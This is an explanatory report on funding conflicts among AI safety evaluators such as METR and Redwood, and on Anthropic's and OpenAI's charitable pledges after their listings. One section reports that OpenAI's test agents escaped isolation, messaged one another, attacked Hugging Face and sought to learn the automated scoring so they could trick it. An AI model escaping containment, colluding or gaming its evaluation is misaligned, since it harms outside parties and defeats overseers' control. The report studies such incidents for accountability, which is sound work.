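Companies also let METR use their models free of charge, for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Because METR otherwise has to pay for computing, this access is a form of support from the companies it assesses.

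### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine what the agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigators' 91-page analysis.

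According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automated scoring worked, so that they could trick it.

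Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working for METR under contract. Cotra had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. This supports Bass's complaint that people in the field "just shuffle between organizations", although few people outside it would have had the skills for the job.

The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, after OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data that the investigators had pointed out.

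OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Outside judgement on these subjects would have been the most awkward for the company.

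OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the terms they had agreed. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. In a footnote, METR added that it had been "consciously aware" that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this awareness had affected its "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions.

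The footnote is the best evidence that anything influenced the investigators, and that influence came from OpenAI, the company they were investigating. Owners of Anthropic shares would, if anything, have gained from a harsh report on OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US transport safety board gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

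### Does the money compromise the evaluators?

Bass argues that the evaluator can't be trusted to judge Anthropic because it needs money from a donor who becomes richer when Anthropic does well. In Bass's words, the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll".

The first step is largely right. Moskovitz and Tuna can't take the profits for themselves, but whichever nonprofit owns the shares will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers. If the stake is worth $7.7 billion, a 1 percent fall in the share price costs its owner $77 million, about twice Redwood's $36 million grant. A donor who cared only about the portfolio's value would have good reason to dislike a damaging report about Anthropic.

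On the day of the listing, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down". A general slowdown would probably reduce the value of the shares, and his statement makes it easier for grantees to criticise the company. But the financial interest remains, and grantees can't be sure how he would react to a finding that badly hurt Anthropic in particular.

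The second step is true of Redwood but unproven for METR, which does not list Good Ventures among its many supporters. METR does have a past link to the same funder, because it began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded in 2022. But Bass's claim was about the present, and "on Anthropic's payroll" is wrong according to METR's own account of its income. It would be fair to say that some of METR's donors own Anthropic shares, that how much of its budget they provide is unknown, and that Anthropic and other companies let it use their models for free.

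Even when both steps hold, the conclusion also requires that the donor's interest somehow affect the evaluator's work. The donor might ask for changes, or the evaluator's staff might soften a finding to protect the next grant, but Bass gives no example of either.

METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. It lists several reviews of the company's safety work, including one that found new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR questioned the methodology of risk reports, the documents in which developers assess the dangers of their own models. Mowshowitz (2026), who has helped distribute Tallinn's money, covered this in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which called the company's safety culture relatively strong but "still inadequate". Nolan reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the movement's income depends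 on staying on good terms with the company.

Adverse findings don't prove independence, since an evaluator could publish small criticisms and leave out large ones. They should still count as evidence against Bass's theory, but it's unclear that he would accept them. He argues both that evaluators protect Anthropic and that they exaggerate the danger of AI, because fear produces hype for Anthropic's models and demand for regulation. His theory can't be tested against METR's results, because it would explain a mild report as protecting the company and an alarming one as spreading fear.

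The second half of his argument doesn't depend on the shares. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a similar case with less about Good Ventures. The group, which campaigns against online censorship, calls METR Anthropic's "favored" evaluator and objects that "the people defining the danger are proposed as its official referees". If Congress required AI companies to accept outside evaluators, METR would gain influence and probably income. This is a real conflict of interest, though auditors and safety inspectors have it too. The usual remedies are to have several competing evaluators and to publish enough of their methods for others to check.

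Stan made a more modest argument, which is harder to dismiss, that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. Berger had told Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI completed their listings. Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion in its offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). An evaluator that exposed a serious problem could lower the value of the shares that fund its field. This would be true even if every donor and evaluator behaved perfectly, and it is a good reason to want more money from governments and from donors who don't own AI shares.

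### Stepping aside and separating the money

Funders usually handle a conflict of interest by having the conflicted person step aside. Open Philanthropy's policy covered conflicts in investigating and recommending grants. Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI policy, resigned from Anthropic's board because the role conflicted with his policy work. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, wrote that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his part in its funding decisions, and he later left the organization.

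These steps work for staff because someone else can take over the decision, but not for Moskovitz and Tuna, who have the final say on what Good Ventures pays for. If Good Ventures owns the Anthropic shares, the foundation itself has the conflict, which would remain even if both of them recused themselves. Moving the shares out of their personal accounts addressed the suspicion that they wanted to get richer, but not the suspicion that the foundation has a stake worth billions of dollars in one of the companies its grantees assess.

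The nonprofit could weaken that link by selling the shares over time and buying a broad index fund, or by putting them under managers who tell nobody at the foundation what they hold. Good Ventures could also fund evaluators through a fixed endowment that it can't take back. Each option has a drawback. An early sale, for example, would have given up most of the gain since 2025, and with it a lot of money for malaria nets and AI safety research.

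In October 2026 Coefficient Giving adopted a stricter rule for other shares, which it receives when it invests in for-profit companies working on AI safety or biosecurity instead of giving them grants. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving will now normally donate any such shares it receives to the foundation immediately, to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent".

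Suppose Coefficient Giving invests $10 million in a start-up that sells software for monitoring AI agents, and one of its policy grantees then recommends that the law require such software. Under the old arrangement, critics could say that the funder stood to profit from the recommendation, but under the new one the profit goes toward buying bed nets.

Good Ventures could still benefit a little. It already gives the Against Malaria Foundation a lot of money, so if the shares paid the charity $50 million, Good Ventures could in theory give $50 million less. That seems unlikely to matter soon, because the charity doesn't expect cash from the shares for some time. It also says it could use $4–5 billion of new funding over six years, so the money would probably add to its budget rather than replace a grant.

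The rule's main weakness is that it covers only equity that Coefficient Giving receives from its own investments from now on. Moskovitz and Tuna bought their Anthropic shares years earlier, and the charity's announcement doesn't mention those shares. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving also accepts the critics' basic premise that owning shares in an AI company can make a funder's policy work look less independent. If that justifies giving away a small stake in a start-up, it applies much more strongly to billions of dollars of Anthropic stock. Coefficient Giving could correctly answer that it controls its own investments but not the couple's, but it would help if the couple explained what the nonprofit intends to do with the shares.

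### How a funder can tilt a field without corrupting anyone

Bass looks for evaluators who change their findings to please a donor. A funder can greatly affect a field even if nobody does this. The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor discussed this problem in a 2026 essay about Anthropic's $200 million for social science.

The money appears to be the fund that Anthropic described in July in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). It pays outside researchers to study how society can prepare for AI's economic effects. Its priorities include how AI changes work inside companies and how to help people through "AI-driven transitions". These are useful questions, and Anthropic could fund them without interfering in any study. But they mostly assume that AI will spread quickly and ask how everyone else should adapt. The list has less for an economist who wants to know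 whether governments should slow the spread of AI or break up the companies that sell it.

In a hypothetical field of 100 economists, 50 study how to adapt to AI and 50 study whether to restrict it. Without outside money, each economist trains one new researcher every five years, who takes up the same subject. If a company funds only the first group, each economist in that group can afford to train two.

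| | Study adaptation | Study restriction | Adaptation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50 percent |
| After five years | 150 | 100 | 60 percent |
| After ten years | 450 | 200 | 69 percent |

Every economist in this example is honest, and nobody has changed their mind or hidden a result. The company hasn't taken money away from anyone, and the number of critics has doubled in five years. But a journalist or senator who asks economists in the field what to do about AI will now mostly hear about adaptation, and may mistake this for a consensus based on the evidence.

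Rules about editorial control don't prevent this bias. Disclosing each grant doesn't either, because the bias lies in which studies exist, and each study looks sound on its own. Remedies include having funders with different interests and letting people who don't work for the funder choose both the questions and the recipients.

Donors select evaluators in a similar way. An evaluator who thinks the fear of catastrophe is overblown, or who cares mainly about bias and fraud, will probably raise less money. This would be true even if Good Ventures had never owned Anthropic shares.

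AI companies also select evaluators by deciding whom to give access, and there is direct evidence that this affects how evaluators work. For a pilot study in early 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR's need for good working relationships with the companies affected how it designed the process. It offered them a "silent exit option", apparently so that a company could withdraw without METR announcing it. METR also left some interesting details that supported its main claims out of the public version without explicitly noting their omission.

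An evaluator that refused such terms might be more independent, but it would see much less. Over time, the companies can therefore end up working mostly with evaluators willing to compromise, without bribing or threatening any of them. More money from donors would not solve this, because donors can pay an evaluator's staff but can't give them access to the companies.

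## Charitable pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI: what was promised and on what conditions

Anthropic sold its first public shares in November 2026 at $83 each. At that price, the shares that the company, its employees and its seven co-founders had promised to give away were worth about $248 billion, roughly 250 times what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Most of the people who made these pledges could not yet sell or donate their shares. The co-founders, whose pledges make up nearly half of the total, can still change their minds. The OpenAI Foundation has assets of similar value and has so far announced only a small part of its plans for them.

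### The founders' pledges and the employee match

Anthropic's co-founders pledged at the company's founding to give away 80 percent of their equity. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public, describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges have no legal force, and the founders have not settled when they will give, how much or to whom. They also can't start soon, because a lock-up agreement stops them from selling shares for up to a year after the listing, though it may end earlier for some shares.

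The employee scheme is further along. About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. If a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares, charity gets 4,000, worth about $351,000 at the 23 November price of $87.64 a share. The same pledge from a newer employee gives charity 2,000 shares.

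According to Canelakes, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion, an average match of 2.3 to one. If every pledge is matched at either three to one or one to one, employees with the higher rate pledged about 65 percent of the stock. The average match on new pledges will fall as newer staff, who get the lower rate, make up more of the company.

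Shareholders bear the cost of Anthropic's match, for which the company recorded $541 million in expenses in 2025, about 4 percent of its operating expenses. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* treated the expense as a warning to investors. Employees can also put their shares in donor-advised funds, which have no minimum yearly payout, so charities may wait years for money that employees have already irrevocably given away.

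### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) a fund that would hold 5 percent of the company's shares, "subject to stockholder approval". The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. Anthropic promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

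AI safety groups can't count on much of this money. Anthropic said that it keeps its safety research inside the company because that research has commercial value as well as public benefit, and that it created the fund for other purposes. The announcement neither rules out nor promises grants to outside safety groups.

The status of the stockholder vote is also unclear. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a video essay from a site built with Anthropic's model, compared the announcement with the S-1 that Anthropic filed eight days later. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that it had already contributed 846,840,960 shares to the fund, and did not mention a vote. On the same day, Gamboa (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits*, that shareholders still had to approve the fund after the listing.

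Anthropic may have obtained approval in those eight days, since the main owners of a private company can often consent in writing. Alternatively, Gamboa may have relied on the older announcement. If a vote is still to come, it probably won't be much of an obstacle, because the founders have 50.1 percent of the general vote and could pass an ordinary resolution on their own.

The fund's ownership matters more than the vote. Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company that it owns, so the shares are in a subsidiary and have not left the company. Until Anthropic's directors approve a governance structure for the fund, they decide where its money goes and may donate or sell the shares. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a financially disinterested trust elects four of the seven directors and the general shareholder vote elects three. This gives the public some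 protection, but the same directors also have to pay for computing, and about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the directors could use the shares for the company's own needs in a bad year.

The directors may also add up to 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50 percent above the last milestone, starting from $83. The first milestone is $124.50, and the closing price must exceed it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. The company has about 18 billion shares, including those it owes to staff, so 2 percent is about 360 million. If the price rose 42 percent from its 23 November level to $124.50 and the directors added the maximum, the fund's shares would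 be worth about $150 billion, roughly double the $74 billion they were worth on that date.

Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledges and the employee scheme together dedicate "roughly 20%" of its shares to the public good. The published estimates add up to about 18 percent, including 8 percentage points from the founders' pledges, which are revocable.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26 percent of OpenAI and appoints the company's board. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued the stake at about $130 billion, implying a value of $500 billion for the whole company. That valuation may be far too low, because Stevens (2026) had written two days earlier, in *In nearly 2 decades of leading philanthropy at the Milken Institute*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were each expected to list at $1 trillion or more. At $1 trillion,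 the foundation's stake would be worth about $260 billion.

In autumn 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to two programmes, one on curing diseases and one on AI resilience. The only timeframe it gave was "the years ahead". The $25 billion is about 19 percent of the stake at Olson's valuation, so the foundation has not yet announced a purpose for most of its wealth.

The widely reported $1 billion is for the foundation's first year of large-scale giving. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least that much over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. That year ends around March 2027. The $1 billion includes early spending from the $25 billion, so adding the two sums would count some money twice.

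The foundation announced its first $100 million of life sciences grants in April 2026, and in June it was preparing at least $130 million for AI resilience. Together these come to a little under a quarter of the first year's $1 billion. A separate $50 million fund for community groups dates from 2025.

Nobody outside the foundation knows how much will go to AI safety, meaning work to keep AI systems under control. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba lists model safety as one of the resilience programme's four areas but does not say how the money will be divided. An equal split of the first $130 million would give model safety about $33 million, close to what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all its causes in 2025.

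Zaremba wants independent institutions to test AI models. He also co-founded OpenAI, and nearly all of the foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. An evaluator that took the foundation's money would have a funder with a much larger stake in one AI company than Moskovitz and Tuna ever had in Anthropic.

A new safety group has no obvious way to ask the OpenAI Foundation for a grant. In June the foundation's home page had a form to sign up for news but none to apply for money. The community fund did take applications, but its first window closed in early October 2025, according to DHInsights. Staff apparently look for the resilience programme's grantees themselves, which favours groups they already know.

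### The terms side by side

| Pledge | Who is bound | Instrument | When | Who chooses recipients | What the law makes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80 percent | Nobody | A personal promise each founder can withdraw | No date; lock-up of up to a year | Each founder | Gifts of shares by directors and top executives, but not who receives them |
| Employee pledges and match | Anthropic, for the match | A company donation plan, filed with the S-1 | Mostly from spring 2027 | Each employee | The yearly cost of the match, but not the donors' names |
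| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, which owns the fund | A transfer of shares to a subsidiary | Shares moved by 26 October 2026; no date for grants | Anthropic's board, for now | Large sums in the company's accounts, but no list of recipients |
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | The foundation, by its own announcement | A public statement | First $1 billion by about March 2027; no date for the rest | The foundation's board and staff | A yearly tax return that lists its larger grants |

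The OpenAI Foundation's money is the most securely committed to charity, even though the foundation has no timetable for spending most of it. Its shares already belong to a nonprofit, which must use them for its mission and can't give them to private owners, whereas Anthropic's founders could legally keep all of theirs. But the foundation's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and its directors could argue that keeping a large stake in OpenAI serves that mission better than selling it to fund grants.

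Anthropic set up its fund as a company so that it could switch between forms of giving. As at Open Philanthropy, this flexibility comes with less disclosure, because the fund does not have to publish a yearly list of its grants.

### From shares to yearly grants

Pledged shares can fund research only after someone sells them, and no one has announced how fast that will happen. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year. None of these donors has adopted that rate, but it is a reasonable starting point for estimates.

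| Source | Value on 23 November 2026 | Grants a year at 5 percent | Value after an 80 percent fall | Grants a year at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $3.7 billion | $15 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Employee pledges and match | $70 billion | $3.5 billion | $14 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | $5.9 billion | $24 billion | $1.2 billion |
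| OpenAI Foundation, at Olson's valuation | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | $26 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Total | $392 billion | $19.6 billion | $79 billion | $3.9 billion |

An 80 percent fall is severe, but some companies that suffered one later did very well. Amazon's shares, for example, lost more than 90 percent of their value after the dot-com boom. Anthropic's shares fell by about 10 percent between the end of their first day of trading and 23 November. TechCrunch valued the company's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, at $156 billion on the first day. Canelakes repeated the calculation two trading days later and got $144 billion.

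The damage would be worse for a donor that had promised fixed sums. If the Public Benefit Fund promised grantees $3.7 billion a year, it would have to sell about 42 million shares a year at $87.64 each. After an 80 percent fall in the share price, it would have to sell about 212 million a year, a quarter of what it has, so it would have to break its promises or run out of shares in four years. Grantees who had hired staff because of those promises would be in much the same position as the FTX Future Fund's grantees in 2022. The fund could prevent most of this by selling some shares early and keeping the proceeds in cash or bonds, though it would miss any further rise in the price of those shares.

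A fall in AI companies' value would also affect most of the field's donors at once, including those who already own Anthropic shares. A safety group that lost a grant from an Anthropic employee could not count on the OpenAI Foundation to replace it, because whatever lowered one company's value would probably lower the other's. The timing could be especially bad if a serious AI accident caused the fall, since outside investigators would then have the most work to do.

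### Berger's $40 billion a year

Berger put the $40 billion a year that AI wealth might add to American philanthropy at four or five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. Stan pointed out that the figure was a model's estimate rather than a pledge, and that it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI completing their listings. Anthropic has now completed its listing, while OpenAI's was still a plan in October.

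Berger's number is close to an earlier one from Nan Ransohoff, who runs a public goods team at the payments company Stripe. In May she estimated that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to charitable giving. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, called this "napkin math" about "intended philanthropy". Some of what people intend to give never reaches a charity, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit on these donors' giving than "at least" suggests.

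If the owners of the four sources in the table gave away 5 percent a year, they would supply about half of Berger's $40 billion. To supply all of it, they would have to give about 10 percent. Otherwise, other donors, such as investors in AI companies and employees who give outside the matching scheme, would have to make up the difference. A higher valuation for OpenAI would also help. The projection is possible, but it requires people who have never given on this scale to do so quickly.

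Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so another $40 billion a year would increase giving by about 6 percent. The effect on AI safety funding could be much larger. If one-twentieth of the new money went to the field, it would receive $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient Giving expects to give it in 2026.

### How reporters described the conditions

Most journalists who covered the Public Benefit Fund in October mentioned the stockholder vote, but seldom prominently. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an automated audit of the coverage, found the condition in the text of five of six articles and in none of the headlines. KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* included it in the summary at the top. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) left it out of the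 headline and summary, and Olson's article did not mention it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) was more useful than most because it led with the lack of information about who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

Coverage of the founders' promise was less precise. Pollard called it a "$112 billion commitment". The sum is correct at the offer price, but "commitment" is too strong a word for a promise the founders can revoke. Canelakes reported the S-1's wording a day later, so readers who saw only Pollard's story would have had little idea how weak the promise was.

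Reporters also misstated the OpenAI Foundation's plans. Taylor had written that the foundation "expects to invest" at least $1 billion in four areas. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*, reported this as a pledge to grant the money, and Fortune's headline said the money was for jobs lost to AI, which was only one of the areas. DHInsights reported the $50 million community fund as $50 billion. Stevens presented the additional $37 billion a year as an estimate of what "will flow" to philanthropy, without mentioning that it was based on what people intended to give.

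Nearly all of these slips make the money sound larger or more certain than it is, though none is serious alone and several probably happened because editors were trying to fit a headline. A charity director who budgeted from the headlines would overestimate how much money is coming and how soon.

### After the listing

Pollard found nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare already trying to attract donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees, though they did not expect much before spring, when many employees can first sell or give away most of their shares. The company's own early gifts since its listing plans became public have gone to Bay Area charities instead. It promised them $50 million through the San Francisco Foundation, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help homeless people and a firefighters' toy programme.

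Advisers want these donors too. Stevens, who leads the Milken Institute's work with philanthropists, addressed her Fortune article to technology workers about to become wealthy and described what her institute could teach them. Coefficient Giving and Longview offer similar help, and Habryka built Lightcone Commons partly for such donors. The OpenAI Foundation has hired from the same small group of experts. Jacob Trefethen, who runs its life sciences programme, oversaw more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient Giving. Competition among advisers should give donors better advice and more choice, but if the advisers all recommend people they know, the number of donors could grow much faster than the number of groups with a real chance of a grant.

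Some critics doubt the company's motives for giving. Gamboa reported the complaint that AI companies use donations to win goodwill from a public worried about jobs and safety. Bella DeVaan, of the Institute for Policy Studies, argued that without tax reform and better regulation nobody can be sure a public benefit corporation serves the public. Political opponents have also searched the founders' past statements on charity. After the October announcement, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei wrote that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Health economists routinely make such comparisons, but donors who give openly and explain their reasoning should expect attacks like this.

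The biggest worry for AI safety is that safety groups will depend on the companies they study. METR refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, but it has enough other supporters to do without them. A smaller evaluator with a budget of $20 million might accept another $40 million from Anthropic employees and triple its staff. If those employees' shares then fell by 80 percent and their gifts fell in proportion, the evaluator's budget would drop from $60 million to $28 million and it would have to dismiss about half its staff. Its managers would know this when deciding how to word a report on Anthropic, even if no employee threatened them.

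There are still good reasons for optimism. The field has suffered for years from having one very large donor, and when Good Ventures left several areas in 2024, groups in those areas had few alternatives. Anthropic's employees will decide individually where their shares go. Many probably hold similar views about AI, but a group that one employee dislikes can still ask hundreds of others. Even if an 80 percent fall reduced grants from the sources in the table to $3.9 billion a year, they would be nearly four times the total Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

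Some of the founders also cared about effective giving long before they had any money. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students sharing a car, they discussed how to find the charities that do the most good. This history isn't binding, but it makes the pledges more believable than if they had first appeared just before the listing. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired many effective altruists, told Pollard that the new wealth was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

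The Public Benefit Fund's dependence on the share price may suit part of its purpose. If AI puts many people out of work, the companies that sell it will probably be very profitable, and the fund will have the most money when displaced workers need it. Safety research needs steadier support, which a donor could provide by selling shares next spring and paying an evaluator three years of funding in advance. The evaluator could then publish a damaging report without risking that money.
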